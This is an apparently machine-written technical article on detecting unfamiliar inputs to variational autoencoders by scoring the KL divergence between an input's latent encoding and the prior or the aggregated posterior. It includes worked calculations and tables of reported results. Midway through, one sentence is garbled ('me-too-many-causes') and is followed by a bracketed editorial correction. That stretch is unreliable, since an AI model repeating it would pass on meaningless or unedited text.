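# Divergence between latent distributions as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs to generative models

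## Latent-variable models and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

A generative model is a statistical model of how a body of data came about. One trained on photographs, for instance, can produce new images that resemble them. Many generative models build each example from latent variables, which are a list of hidden numbers. Some can also take an input and return a probability distribution over the latent values that could have produced it. The divergence between that distribution and the one for the training data can serve as a score of how unfamiliar the input is. Engineers want such a score because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even if its training data contained nothing of that kind.

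In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained a network in CARLA, a driving simulator, to turn camera images into steering commands on a straight road. The steering was accurate on scenes like those in the training set. When they raised the precipitation to 60%, beyond anything in the training images, the steering errors were large enough that the car hit a side wall. In another run, the brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds, and the predictions were wrong from then on. A steering angle doesn't show whether it is correct, so a separate monitor has to raise an alarm. With an alarm, the car could have switched to a controller that uses radar or lidar instead of the camera. The monitor would need to be quick, since systems of this kind typically sample their sensors every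 50 to 100 milliseconds.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. A detector has to classify a single input, and its builders usually have only in-distribution examples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which other distributions matter. Every detector therefore relies on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

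Most detectors return a number, higher for less familiar inputs, and leave the cut-off to the user. Researchers compare them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than OOD ones. Because AUROC covers all possible cut-offs, papers often add the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. For the car, an FPR95 of 0.3 would mean an alarm on three in ten ordinary frames. Some papers instead treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.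 The two versions can give different values.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of these scores build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE starts from a prior p(z) over the latent variables z, usually a standard Gaussian, in which every dimension is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network, the decoder, maps a latent vector to a distribution over data, p(x|z). To generate an image, the model draws z from the prior and decodes it. Computing the likelihood of an existing image x would require averaging p(x|z) over the prior, and that integral is intractable for images. A second network, the encoder, avoids this problem by identifying latent values that could plausibly have generated x. It outputs a distribution q(z|x), called the encoding of x, which is usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each dimension.

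The two networks train together on an objective that Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, write as a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E runs over latent vectors drawn from the encoding. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training maximizes its average over the training data. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when draws from the encoding decode to something close to x. The second, the rate, grows as the encoding moves away from the prior. Without the rate, the encoder could give every training image its own tiny region, and a fresh draw from the prior would mostly land in the gaps between them. Too heavy a rate penalty shrinks every encoding back to the prior, so that it carries no information about its input. The β-VAE multiplies the rate by an adjustable factor β. Ramakrishna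 and colleagues used a β-VAE with 30 latent variables on their driving images and found the latent space uninformative once β reached 1.9.

KL in the formula stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two densities q and p it is the expected log-ratio, taken under the first:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)] dz

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. If q is a fair coin and p is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.51 and KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

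One more distribution comes up constantly. Averaging the encodings of all n training inputs gives the aggregated posterior:

q(z) = (1/n) Σ q(z|xᵢ)

Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019), in *Anomaly scores for generative models*, use this average, the aggregated posterior, in their account of VAE training. A single encoding often covers only a small region of latent space, and the aggregated posterior combines the encodings to show where the training data lies in that space. The rate term pulls each encoding towards the prior, so the aggregated posterior tends to resemble the prior too, but the objective doesn't force the two to match.

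### Why the likelihood disappoints

The obvious score is the likelihood the model assigns to an input, which requires no comparison of latent distributions. Training raises the likelihood of the training data, and a density has to integrate to one, so one would expect other inputs to have lower density. The idea of rejecting inputs with low density goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

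Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind it was trained on, even when the two kinds look easy to tell apart. They trained Glow, a normalising flow (an invertible model that maps each input to exactly one latent point), on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. They measured the results in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of a house number was about 3,300 bits higher on average. The whole histogram had shifted, so outliers did not cause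 the difference. The same reversal occurred with VAEs, with PixelCNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, and with other pairs of datasets, including clothing images against handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

For VAEs, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.161 for the likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The VAEs also reconstructed the SVHN house numbers well, which weakens the case for reconstruction error, the other popular score.

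Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the test with a modern continuous flow and got 0.105. Reversing the sign of the score would raise that to 0.895, but it would also lower the result from 0.980 to 0.020 when SVHN is the training set and CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar one. Choosing the right sign therefore requires knowing beforehand what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, can also fail catastrophically.

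Differences in pixel variance may help explain this asymmetry. In the 2018 experiments, Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 but smaller variances, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they reduced the variance further by fading images towards grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

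The following year, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation based on the geometry of high dimensions. The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions peaks at the origin, but its samples almost never fall there. The squared norm of a sample is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, which averages d, so the norm stays close to √d. For d = 3,072 that is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The density at the origin is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at that radius, but the shell around that radius has so much more volume that it holds practically all the probability. If the mean of the Gaussian is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density of any, but samples will almost never look like it. The typical set consists of the inputs whose negative log-likelihood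 is close to its average under the model, which is the model's entropy. On this account, images of house numbers resemble the grey image because they have higher density than the training photographs but lie outside the typical set. A detector should then flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low.

The two-sided test helps on the pair of datasets that prompted it. In the replication by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. But on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 0.421, worse than the plain likelihood's 0.496. If the two datasets have overlapping likelihoods, the test separates them poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, give CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, as a natural case. They also show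 that changing the contrast of the unfamiliar images can create such an overlap.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set account and blame models that estimate the density badly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start instead from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one, M for the model and H for entropy. The average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q is then

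KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

A good fit to the training data makes the second term small, but the difference can still be negative if Q has much lower entropy than P. One would expect such a gap in entropy when Q consists of simple images and P of complex ones.

These two explanations seem to me-too-many-causes only at first sight.

 

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should be deleted and replaced by the paragraph that follows.]

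The two explanations are compatible. If no house number could ever appear in CIFAR-10, the true density of house numbers would be zero, KL(Q ‖ M) would be infinite for a perfect model, and that model would correctly rank house numbers below CIFAR-10 images. A real model gives house numbers too much density, and training barely penalises the error. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A component that supplies one sample in a million can have a higher peak density than the main component if it is thin enough, and simple data tend to lie on thin, low-dimensional surfaces. A model can therefore give simple data high density but almost never generate them. Kamkari and colleagues observed the reversal in both flows and diffusion models.

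### From likelihood to latent divergence

Many proposed fixes are still based on the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity, and argues that they all rely on one or a few summary numbers and ignore the richer information inside the model. In a VAE, some of that information is in the encoding. Xiao and colleagues re-optimised the encoding for each test image and used the resulting gain in likelihood as the score. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.161 to 0.876, but it requires an optimisation run for each image.

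Using the latent space also has a practical advantage. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that typical sets are hard to define for data such as natural images, but easy to define for a distribution with independent components, such as the usual prior. However, Šmídl and colleagues show on a toy problem that an encoder can map many different inputs to the same latent region, so an input far from the training data may land in an ordinary part of the latent space.

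A latent-divergence score takes the form S(x) = D(q(z|x), r(z)), and the detector raises an alarm when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Building one involves choosing the encoding, the reference distribution, the divergence and the threshold. The encoding q(z|x) depends on how the encoder was built and trained. The main candidates for the reference distribution r(z) are the prior and the aggregated posterior. The divergence D is most often KL, in either direction. The threshold τ sets how many false alarms the user accepts, and conformal calibration can bound their rate by ranking each new score among the scores of held-out in-distribution data.

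## The KL divergence between an input's encoding and the prior

The simplest latent-divergence score is S(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), the rate from the VAE's training objective, computed for a single input. The usual argument for it is that training penalizes a high rate only on in-distribution inputs, so an OOD input should have a higher rate. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) expect high values from OOD images for this reason, and ran the score on a small robot in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*. The argument is incomplete because familiar inputs also have a substantial rate, and an unfamiliar input's rate can be lower than theirs.

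### The closed form

When the encoding and the prior are both Gaussian, the score needs no numerical integration. Kingma and Welling (2013) gave the formula in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the paper that introduced the VAE. The dimensions are independent in both distributions, so the total divergence is the sum of one term per dimension. Take one dimension, in which the encoding has mean μ and variance σ². The KL divergence is the average of ln q(z|x) − ln p(z) over draws z from the encoding. The two logarithms are

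ln q(z|x) = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (z − μ)²/(2σ²)

ln p(z) = −½ ln(2π) − z²/2

Over draws from the encoding, (z − μ)² averages σ² and z² averages μ² + σ². The first line therefore averages −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½, and the second −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting the second from the first and summing over dimensions gives

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The unit is the nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

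Suppose an encoder with two latent dimensions returns means of 1.5 and −0.5 with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9. The first dimension contributes ½(2.25 + 0.09 − 1 + 2.41) = 1.87 nats. The second contributes ½(0.25 + 0.81 − 1 + 0.21) = 0.14 nats. The score is 2.01 nats, nearly all of it from the first dimension, where the encoding is off-centre and narrow.

A dimension contributes zero only when its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Any departure from that raises the score, though at different speeds:

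| Mean | Standard deviation | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.11 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.90 |

The KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the encoding's mean. Narrowing the encoding increases it much more slowly, since each halving of an already small standard deviation adds only about 0.69 nats. Widening the encoding eventually increases the divergence with the square of the standard deviation, but familiar inputs should rarely have encodings wider than the prior. Training discourages the extra width because it would raise the divergence and usually make the reconstruction worse.

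Different kinds of departure from the prior can also produce the same sum. An unusually placed, vague encoding with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 scores 2 nats, and so does a central, very precise one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.082. To distinguish such cases, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recorded the cross-entropy between encoding and prior and the entropy of the encoding alongside the rate. The rate is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. For the two encodings above, the cross-entropies are 3.42 and 0.92 nats and the entropies are 1.42 and −1.08 nats, so either quantity distinguishes them.

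### Why familiar inputs do not score zero

If the rate measured unfamiliarity directly, training data would score close to zero. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed what its average over the training data consists of. Write the log-ratio inside the KL divergence as a sum, with the aggregated posterior q(z) as a stepping stone:

ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z)]

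Now average both sides over the training inputs and over draws from their encodings. The left side becomes the mean rate. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information I(x;z), which measures how much a latent draw reveals about the input it came from. The last term depends only on z, and draws from the encodings of random training inputs are draws from q(z), so it becomes KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Hence

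mean KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Neither term can be negative, so a mean rate of zero would require zero mutual information, and the latent variables would then carry no information about the data. Hoffman and Johnson likewise argue that a rate near zero is undesirable, because a VAE gets nearly all its modelling power from a strong coupling between x and z.

They measured both terms on VAEs trained on binarised MNIST, a set of 60,000 black-and-white handwritten digits. With two latent dimensions, the mean rate was 7.41 nats, of which 7.20 were mutual information. With 20 dimensions, it was 20.2 nats, made up of 10.67 nats of mutual information and 9.53 of mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. Mutual information would reach its maximum, ln 60,000 ≈ 11.0 nats, if every latent draw identified the training image that produced it. The 20-dimensional model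 came close to that maximum, so its encodings barely overlapped.

The mean rate is thus an upper bound on the mutual information, as *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) notes, and the bound can be loose. In the 20-dimensional model, almost half of the rate was mismatch, which limits how literally a score can be read as "information extracted from x". For a single input, the mismatch is the average of ln [q(z)/p(z)] over its encoding. This log ratio is positive wherever training encodings are denser than the prior, so an ordinary input can score higher because its encoding lies in a crowded region. This is one reason to try reference distributions other than the prior.

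At the opposite extreme, an input whose encoding equals the prior scores zero, the lowest possible value, so a detector that flags high scores would rank it as the most familiar input. But the encoder has extracted no information from it, and the decoder receives samples from the prior, as it would with no input.

An input encoded as the prior would score unusually low in a hypothetical VAE that has ten latent dimensions, gives every familiar input a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, and has an aggregated posterior that matches the prior exactly. The means of the familiar inputs then follow a Gaussian with variance 0.99, and μ² + σ² averages 1 in every dimension. The first three terms of the closed form therefore cancel on average, leaving −½ ln σ² per dimension, or 23.0 nats in total. The average familiar score in this model thus depends only on how narrow the encodings are. Individual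 scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2.2 nats, depending on how far the means lie from the origin. An input encoded as the prior would score zero, more than ten standard deviations below the average.

### One-sided and two-sided thresholds

A one-sided rule raises an alarm when S(x) > τ. Yuhas and colleagues set τ at the 80th percentile of in-distribution scores, so about one in five familiar images scores above τ. Computing AUROC on the raw score also assumes a one-sided rule.

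One-sided rules can work well. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) tested one using a classifier of clothing images from FashionMNIST. The model has an encoder and a rate penalty like a VAE's, but its decoder predicts the label instead of the image, and a learned mixture of Gaussians replaces the standard Gaussian prior. The rate reached an AUROC of 0.927 on handwritten digits, 0.976 on random noise, 0.897 on clothing images turned upside down, and only 0.687 on mirrored ones. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions scored lower on all four. After temperature scaling, which rescales the classifier's outputs, the ordinary classifier scored higher than the rate on noise and upside-down images.

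The rate reflects how unusual an input is, and a network can be right about an unusual input. In a two-dimensional version of the model, the inputs with the highest rates included photographs showing two pairs of trousers, which the network classified correctly. The rate was also worse than predictive entropy at detecting misclassified images (0.847 against 0.912).

A two-sided rule flags inputs whose scores are too low as well as those whose scores are too high. The simplest version thresholds |S(x) − m|, where m is the mean score of in-distribution data. Another flags scores below a lower percentile or above an upper one. Morningstar and colleagues estimate the density of in-distribution scores with a smoothed histogram (a kernel density estimate) and flag values that are rare in either direction.

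In the ten-dimensional example, a one-sided rule with a 5% false-alarm rate flags scores above 27.1 nats. A two-sided rule with the same rate, split equally between the tails, flags scores below 19.7 or above 28.2. The two-sided rule misses unfamiliar inputs that score between 27.1 and 28.2, but it catches every one below 19.7, including the input encoded as the prior. This seems worthwhile when there are no examples of OOD data to show which side they fall on.

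Likelihood results show more clearly than rate results how much the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can matter. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 with a one-sided threshold and 0.870 with the two-sided typicality test. The one-sided threshold did better when the datasets were swapped (0.990 against 0.970) and when the CIFAR-10 model was tested on celebrity portraits (0.914 against 0.848), but these differences are small next to the gain on SVHN. Because Glow is a flow and has no rate of this kind, these results don't establish whether OOD rates tend to fall above or below the familiar range.

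Morningstar and colleagues combined the rate with four other statistics of their VAEs and judged each by how typical its value was. For VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and tested on handwritten digits, the combination scored 0.998, compared with 0.931 for the likelihood alone. The rate may account for some of that gain, but the result is for all five statistics together.

### Posterior collapse and inactive dimensions

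The score fails completely if posterior collapse occurs during training, because the encoder then returns the prior for every input. The KL divergence is zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so the score cannot distinguish them and its AUROC is 0.5.

A collapsed model can still generate good images. The common explanation is that a sufficiently powerful decoder, such as one that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, can model the data without using the latent variables. Any nonzero rate then lowers the ELBO without improving reconstruction. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) makes the more general claim that maximising the ELBO pushes z towards independence from x.

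Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, argue that collapse can occur even at a global optimum of the objective, so decoder strength and poor optimisation do not fully explain it. In one of their examples, z is a standard Gaussian variable and x = θz + noise, with the noise variance chosen so that x always has variance 1. Every θ between 0 and 1 then gives the same distribution of x. The exact encoding of x is a Gaussian with mean θx and variance 1 − θ², so a Gaussian encoder can match it perfectly and the ELBO is also the same for every θ.

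The scores are very different. Putting that encoding into the closed form gives

S(x) = ½ [θ²(x² − 1) − ln(1 − θ²)]

With θ = 0.9, familiar inputs average 0.83 nats and an input at x = 5, five standard deviations from the mean, scores 10.6. With θ = 0, both score zero. The two models fit the data equally well, but only the first can detect unfamiliar inputs through its latent space, so a good ELBO is no evidence that the score works. Yacoby and colleagues conclude that a better encoder or a weaker decoder cannot always prevent collapse, and they propose learning the decoder first, under constraints on what information the latent variables must carry.

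Collapse often affects only some latent dimensions. These inactive dimensions stay at mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the input is, while the encoding in active dimensions changes with the input. Hoffman and Johnson note that other researchers have used the rate term to explain why VAEs tend to "prune out" dimensions. In Hoffman and Johnson's experiment, going from 10 to 20 latent dimensions raised the mean rate only from 19.17 to 20.2 nats, which is consistent with the model leaving much of the added space unused.

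Inactive dimensions add almost nothing to the score of a familiar input. Their contribution for an unfamiliar input is hard to predict, because training only pushes the encoder to output the prior in those dimensions. Some detectors for vehicles and robots sum the KL over selected dimensions only. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe the informative dimensions of their driving model as the ones that cluster near mean 0 and log-variance 0. By the closed form, an encoding at exactly that point has zero KL and carries no information, so closeness to it is a questionable sign that a dimension is informative. It is safer to average each dimension's KL over held-out familiar data and select the dimensions whose averages are clearly above zero.

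### The weight on the rate

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, varied β, the weight that a β-VAE puts on the rate, while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained on binarised MNIST with a powerful pixel-by-pixel decoder and a learned prior:

| β | Mean rate (nats) | Reconstruction cost (nats) | ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 |
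| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |

At β = 0.1 the reconstructions were almost pixel-perfect. At β = 1.0 the latent variables still encoded the digit's identity and stroke width, but individual details varied. At β = 1.1 the model had collapsed, and it reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The ELBO hardly changed between β = 1.0 and 1.1, although the mean rate fell by a factor of more than 10,000. The exact point of collapse depends on the architecture. In the same study, most models with a powerful decoder had collapsed at β = 1, whereas the driving model of Ramakrishna and colleagues became uninformative only at 1.9.

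One latent dimension is enough to see how β acts on the encoding. Suppose the decoder outputs wz plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and let a = w²/s², the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The part of the training loss that depends on the encoding's variance is ½aσ² + ½β(σ² − ln σ²). It is smallest at

σ² = β / (β + a)

For a = 99, the best standard deviation is 0.03 at β = 0.1, 0.10 at β = 1 and 0.20 at β = 4. A larger β widens the encodings and pulls their means towards zero, both of which lower the rate for familiar inputs. In a full model the decoder adapts too, and a dimension with a weak signal can stop carrying information.

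A threshold in nats is therefore valid only for the model it came from. A cut-off of 10 nats might suit the β = 1.0 model in the table, but it would reject almost every familiar digit at β = 0.1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale alone would not affect it. Retraining with another β can change that order, though, because it changes which features of the input the latent variables carry. Anyone who changes β has to reset the threshold and should also recheck the AUROC. Yuhas and colleagues used β = 1.4 with 30 latent dimensions, following earlier work on the same detector.

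### What the score costs

Computing the score takes one pass through the encoder. The encoder outputs the mean and, according to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, typically the logarithm of the standard deviation, which is doubled to give the log term in the closed form. The remaining step is a sum over the latent dimensions, usually a few dozen numbers.

Unlike reconstruction error, the rate doesn't require a decoder pass, so the decoder need not be on the device after training. When the KL has a closed form, computing it also requires no random draws from the encoding, so the same image always gets the same score. Kingma and Welling observe that in this case only the reconstruction term needs such draws during training. Morningstar and colleagues, whose statistics included some without a closed form, averaged over 16 draws per input and had to fix the random seed to make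 the results repeatable. Likelihood regret takes even more computation because it runs an optimisation for every image. The rate takes little enough computation that Yuhas and colleagues could compute it on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer with a 1.4 GHz processor, while the same board steered the robot.

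## What the encoding is compared with

The rate measures how far an encoding is from the prior, which the designers of a VAE usually fix before training. For detection, the encoding should be compared with the training data, and the aggregated posterior describes where that data lies in latent space. The prior is a good substitute for the aggregated posterior only if training has brought the two close together. In Hoffman and Johnson's 20-dimensional model of handwritten digits, they were still 9.53 nats apart.

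*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) found such mismatches in VAEs trained on coloured digits, celebrity portraits and CIFAR-10. A more flexible encoder did not reduce the mismatches, and a more expressive decoder made them worse. On CIFAR-10, the divergence KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) was 44.7 with a decoder that gives each pixel a simple on-off distribution and 256.7 with one that models pixel intensities more closely. Better reconstruction requires encodings that carry more information about the image, which moves the encodings further from the prior. The same experiments showed large regions of latent space where the prior has plenty of mass but the aggregated posterior has almost none. *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) calls this the hole problem. An unfamiliar input whose encoding falls into a hole can have a low rate even though no training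 input has an encoding nearby.

### A two-cluster example

Suppose a model has one latent dimension. Half of the training inputs have encodings with mean 0.954, the other half have encodings with mean −0.954, and every encoding has standard deviation 0.3. The mixture of the two clusters has mean 0 and variance 0.954² + 0.3² = 1.00. It therefore has the same mean and variance as the standard Gaussian prior, but there is a gap in the middle, where the prior is densest. The table gives the KL divergence of three encodings to each reference, again with standard deviation 0.3:

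| Encoding | KL to the prior (nats) | KL to the mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mean 0.954 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar, mean 0 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| Unfamiliar, mean 3 | 5.25 | 24.0 |

The input in the gap scores as more familiar than the training data when encodings are compared with the prior, and only the input far outside both clusters gets a high score. Comparing encodings with the mixture ranks all three inputs correctly. The opposite cluster contributes almost nothing near 0.954, so the mixture's density there is half the encoding's density, and the log-ratio is ln 2 = 0.69. The familiar input's score of 1.20 against the prior therefore consists of 0.69 nats of mutual information and 0.51 nats of mismatch.

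Ordinary training can produce almost exactly this arrangement. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) derived the optimal parameters of a linear VAE with one latent variable for data in two round clusters in the plane, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3). Their formulas place the latent clusters at ±0.947 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the total variance is again 1. The point (0, 0), midway between the clusters, has an encoding centred on 0 and decodes back to (0, 0), so reconstruction error doesn't expose it either. Replacing the prior with the aggregated posterior in the ELBO reduced the problem. Nonlinear VAEs also assigned too much likelihood to the region around the origin, and neither a ten-layer network nor ten times as much data fixed this.

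Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the difficulty to topology. A model that maps latent space to data space continuously and invertibly can't split a single-peaked prior into two separate pieces, so a bridge of fairly high density remains between the clusters. They trained a flow on two clusters in the plane and tested it on points near the midpoint. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and −4.87 for points near the midpoint. With a two-peaked prior, the average near the midpoint fell to −40.11. A VAE is not invertible, so the argument applies to it only approximately.

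### The aggregated posterior

In Hoffman and Johnson's identity for the mean rate, only the mismatch term depends on the reference. That term is zero when the reference is the aggregated posterior, q(z), so no other reference gives the training data a lower average score. *DiVAE* calls the aggregated posterior the theoretically optimal prior in this sense.

Building the aggregate posterior requires no further training, only running the encoder over the training set and storing the mean and variance of every encoding. Its density at a latent point z is then the average of the n stored Gaussian densities at z, which is how Rosca and colleagues estimate it. The KL divergence from a Gaussian to such a mixture has no closed form, so the detector has to draw points from the new encoding and average the log-ratio of the two densities over them. With 60,000 training images and 16 draws, that takes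 960,000 evaluations of a Gaussian density per input, each over all latent dimensions. The KL divergence to the standard normal prior takes only one sum over the latent dimensions.

A second difficulty is that training inputs can score lower than other familiar inputs. The aggregated posterior includes each training encoding with weight 1/n, so q(z) is never smaller than q(z|xᵢ)/n. The log-ratio for a training input, and therefore its score, never exceeds ln n, which is 11.0 nats for 60,000 images. A familiar input from outside the training set has no such limit. If encodings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension and the nearest training mean is 0.5 away, the distance alone adds about 0.5²/(2 × 0.1²) = 12.5 nats. In high dimensions, where training encodings barely overlap, the score behaves much like a distance to individual training encodings. A threshold taken from training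 scores would then reject many ordinary inputs, so it has to come from held-out data.

Inputs from rare groups also score higher than inputs from common ones. If the left cluster in the example held only 1% of the training inputs, an encoding at its centre would score about 4.6 nats, close to −ln 0.01. The unfamiliar encoding at 0 would score about 4.1, so the two would again be ranked in the wrong order. The higher score is defensible because such inputs are unusual, but it means that false alarms will fall mostly on groups with few training examples.

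Another possible remedy is to keep the prior and train the model so that the aggregated posterior matches it. Adversarial autoencoders do this by training a second network to distinguish draws from the two distributions, and they drop the penalty on individual encodings. Rosca and colleagues found that the variance of each Gaussian encoding then collapsed to zero. That would make the KL score useless, because its −½ ln σ² term grows without limit as the variance shrinks, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The method also worked poorly on coloured digits once the model had 1,000 or more latent variables, and failed completely on the portraits.

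### A marginal learned during training

Comparing against a reference takes less compute if the reference summarises the training encodings with far fewer components. A learned marginal m(z) is a distribution whose parameters are trained along with the encoder. Training moves this reference towards the encodings, while the rate penalty pulls the encodings towards the reference. In the VampPrior, which *DiVAE* describes, the components are the encodings of artificial inputs, which are also adjusted during training.

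Alemi and colleagues trained a FashionMNIST classifier with the variational information bottleneck objective, and it has a learned marginal of this kind. The encoder maps each image to a Gaussian over three latent variables, with a full covariance matrix, and the marginal is a mixture of 200 such Gaussians. The mixture has about 2,000 parameters, whereas storing the encodings of all 60,000 training images would take 540,000 numbers.

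The table compares the rate with the entropy of the predicted labels, both for the same network and for an ordinary classifier with the same image-processing layers. The temperature-scaled baseline divides the ordinary classifier's outputs by 100 before computing probabilities. All values are AUROC:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifier, entropy | Ordinary classifier, temperature-scaled | Bottleneck classifier, entropy | Bottleneck classifier, rate |
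|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Clothing, mirrored left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Clothing, upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |

The rate beats the entropy of its own network's label probabilities on all four sets, which suggests that the latent comparison adds information to them. Temperature scaling is a strong competitor and needs almost no extra computation. On upside-down clothing, the rate has a worse AUROC than temperature scaling but a better FPR95 (34.4% against 38.5%). The bottleneck hardly affected accuracy, which was 92.8% compared with 92.9% for the ordinary classifier.

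The result on mirrored clothing was weak because a mirrored T-shirt, for example, is still a plausible T-shirt. Nearly all the shoes in FashionMNIST point to the left, however, and Alemi and colleagues found that mirroring markedly raised the rate for every kind of footwear. The rate stayed about the same for most other classes.

This model is a classifier rather than a generator, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help predict the label. An unfamiliar image can therefore differ from the training images in ways that the three latent variables don't capture. However, the low dimension makes the marginal easier to model, since 200 Gaussians can cover a three-dimensional space far more thoroughly than a 200-dimensional one. The experiment doesn't include a version with a standard Gaussian in place of the mixture, so we can't tell how much of the AUROC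 comes from learning the marginal.

A learned marginal must be built into the model before training. The designer must choose the number of components and guard against degenerate solutions. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) use a Gaussian mixture whose centres are learned prototypes, which the decoder can turn into images for inspection. They add a loss that keeps the familiar region compact without letting it shrink to single points. They report that their detector, which also uses reconstructions, outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a large set of railway images.

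### A reference fitted after training

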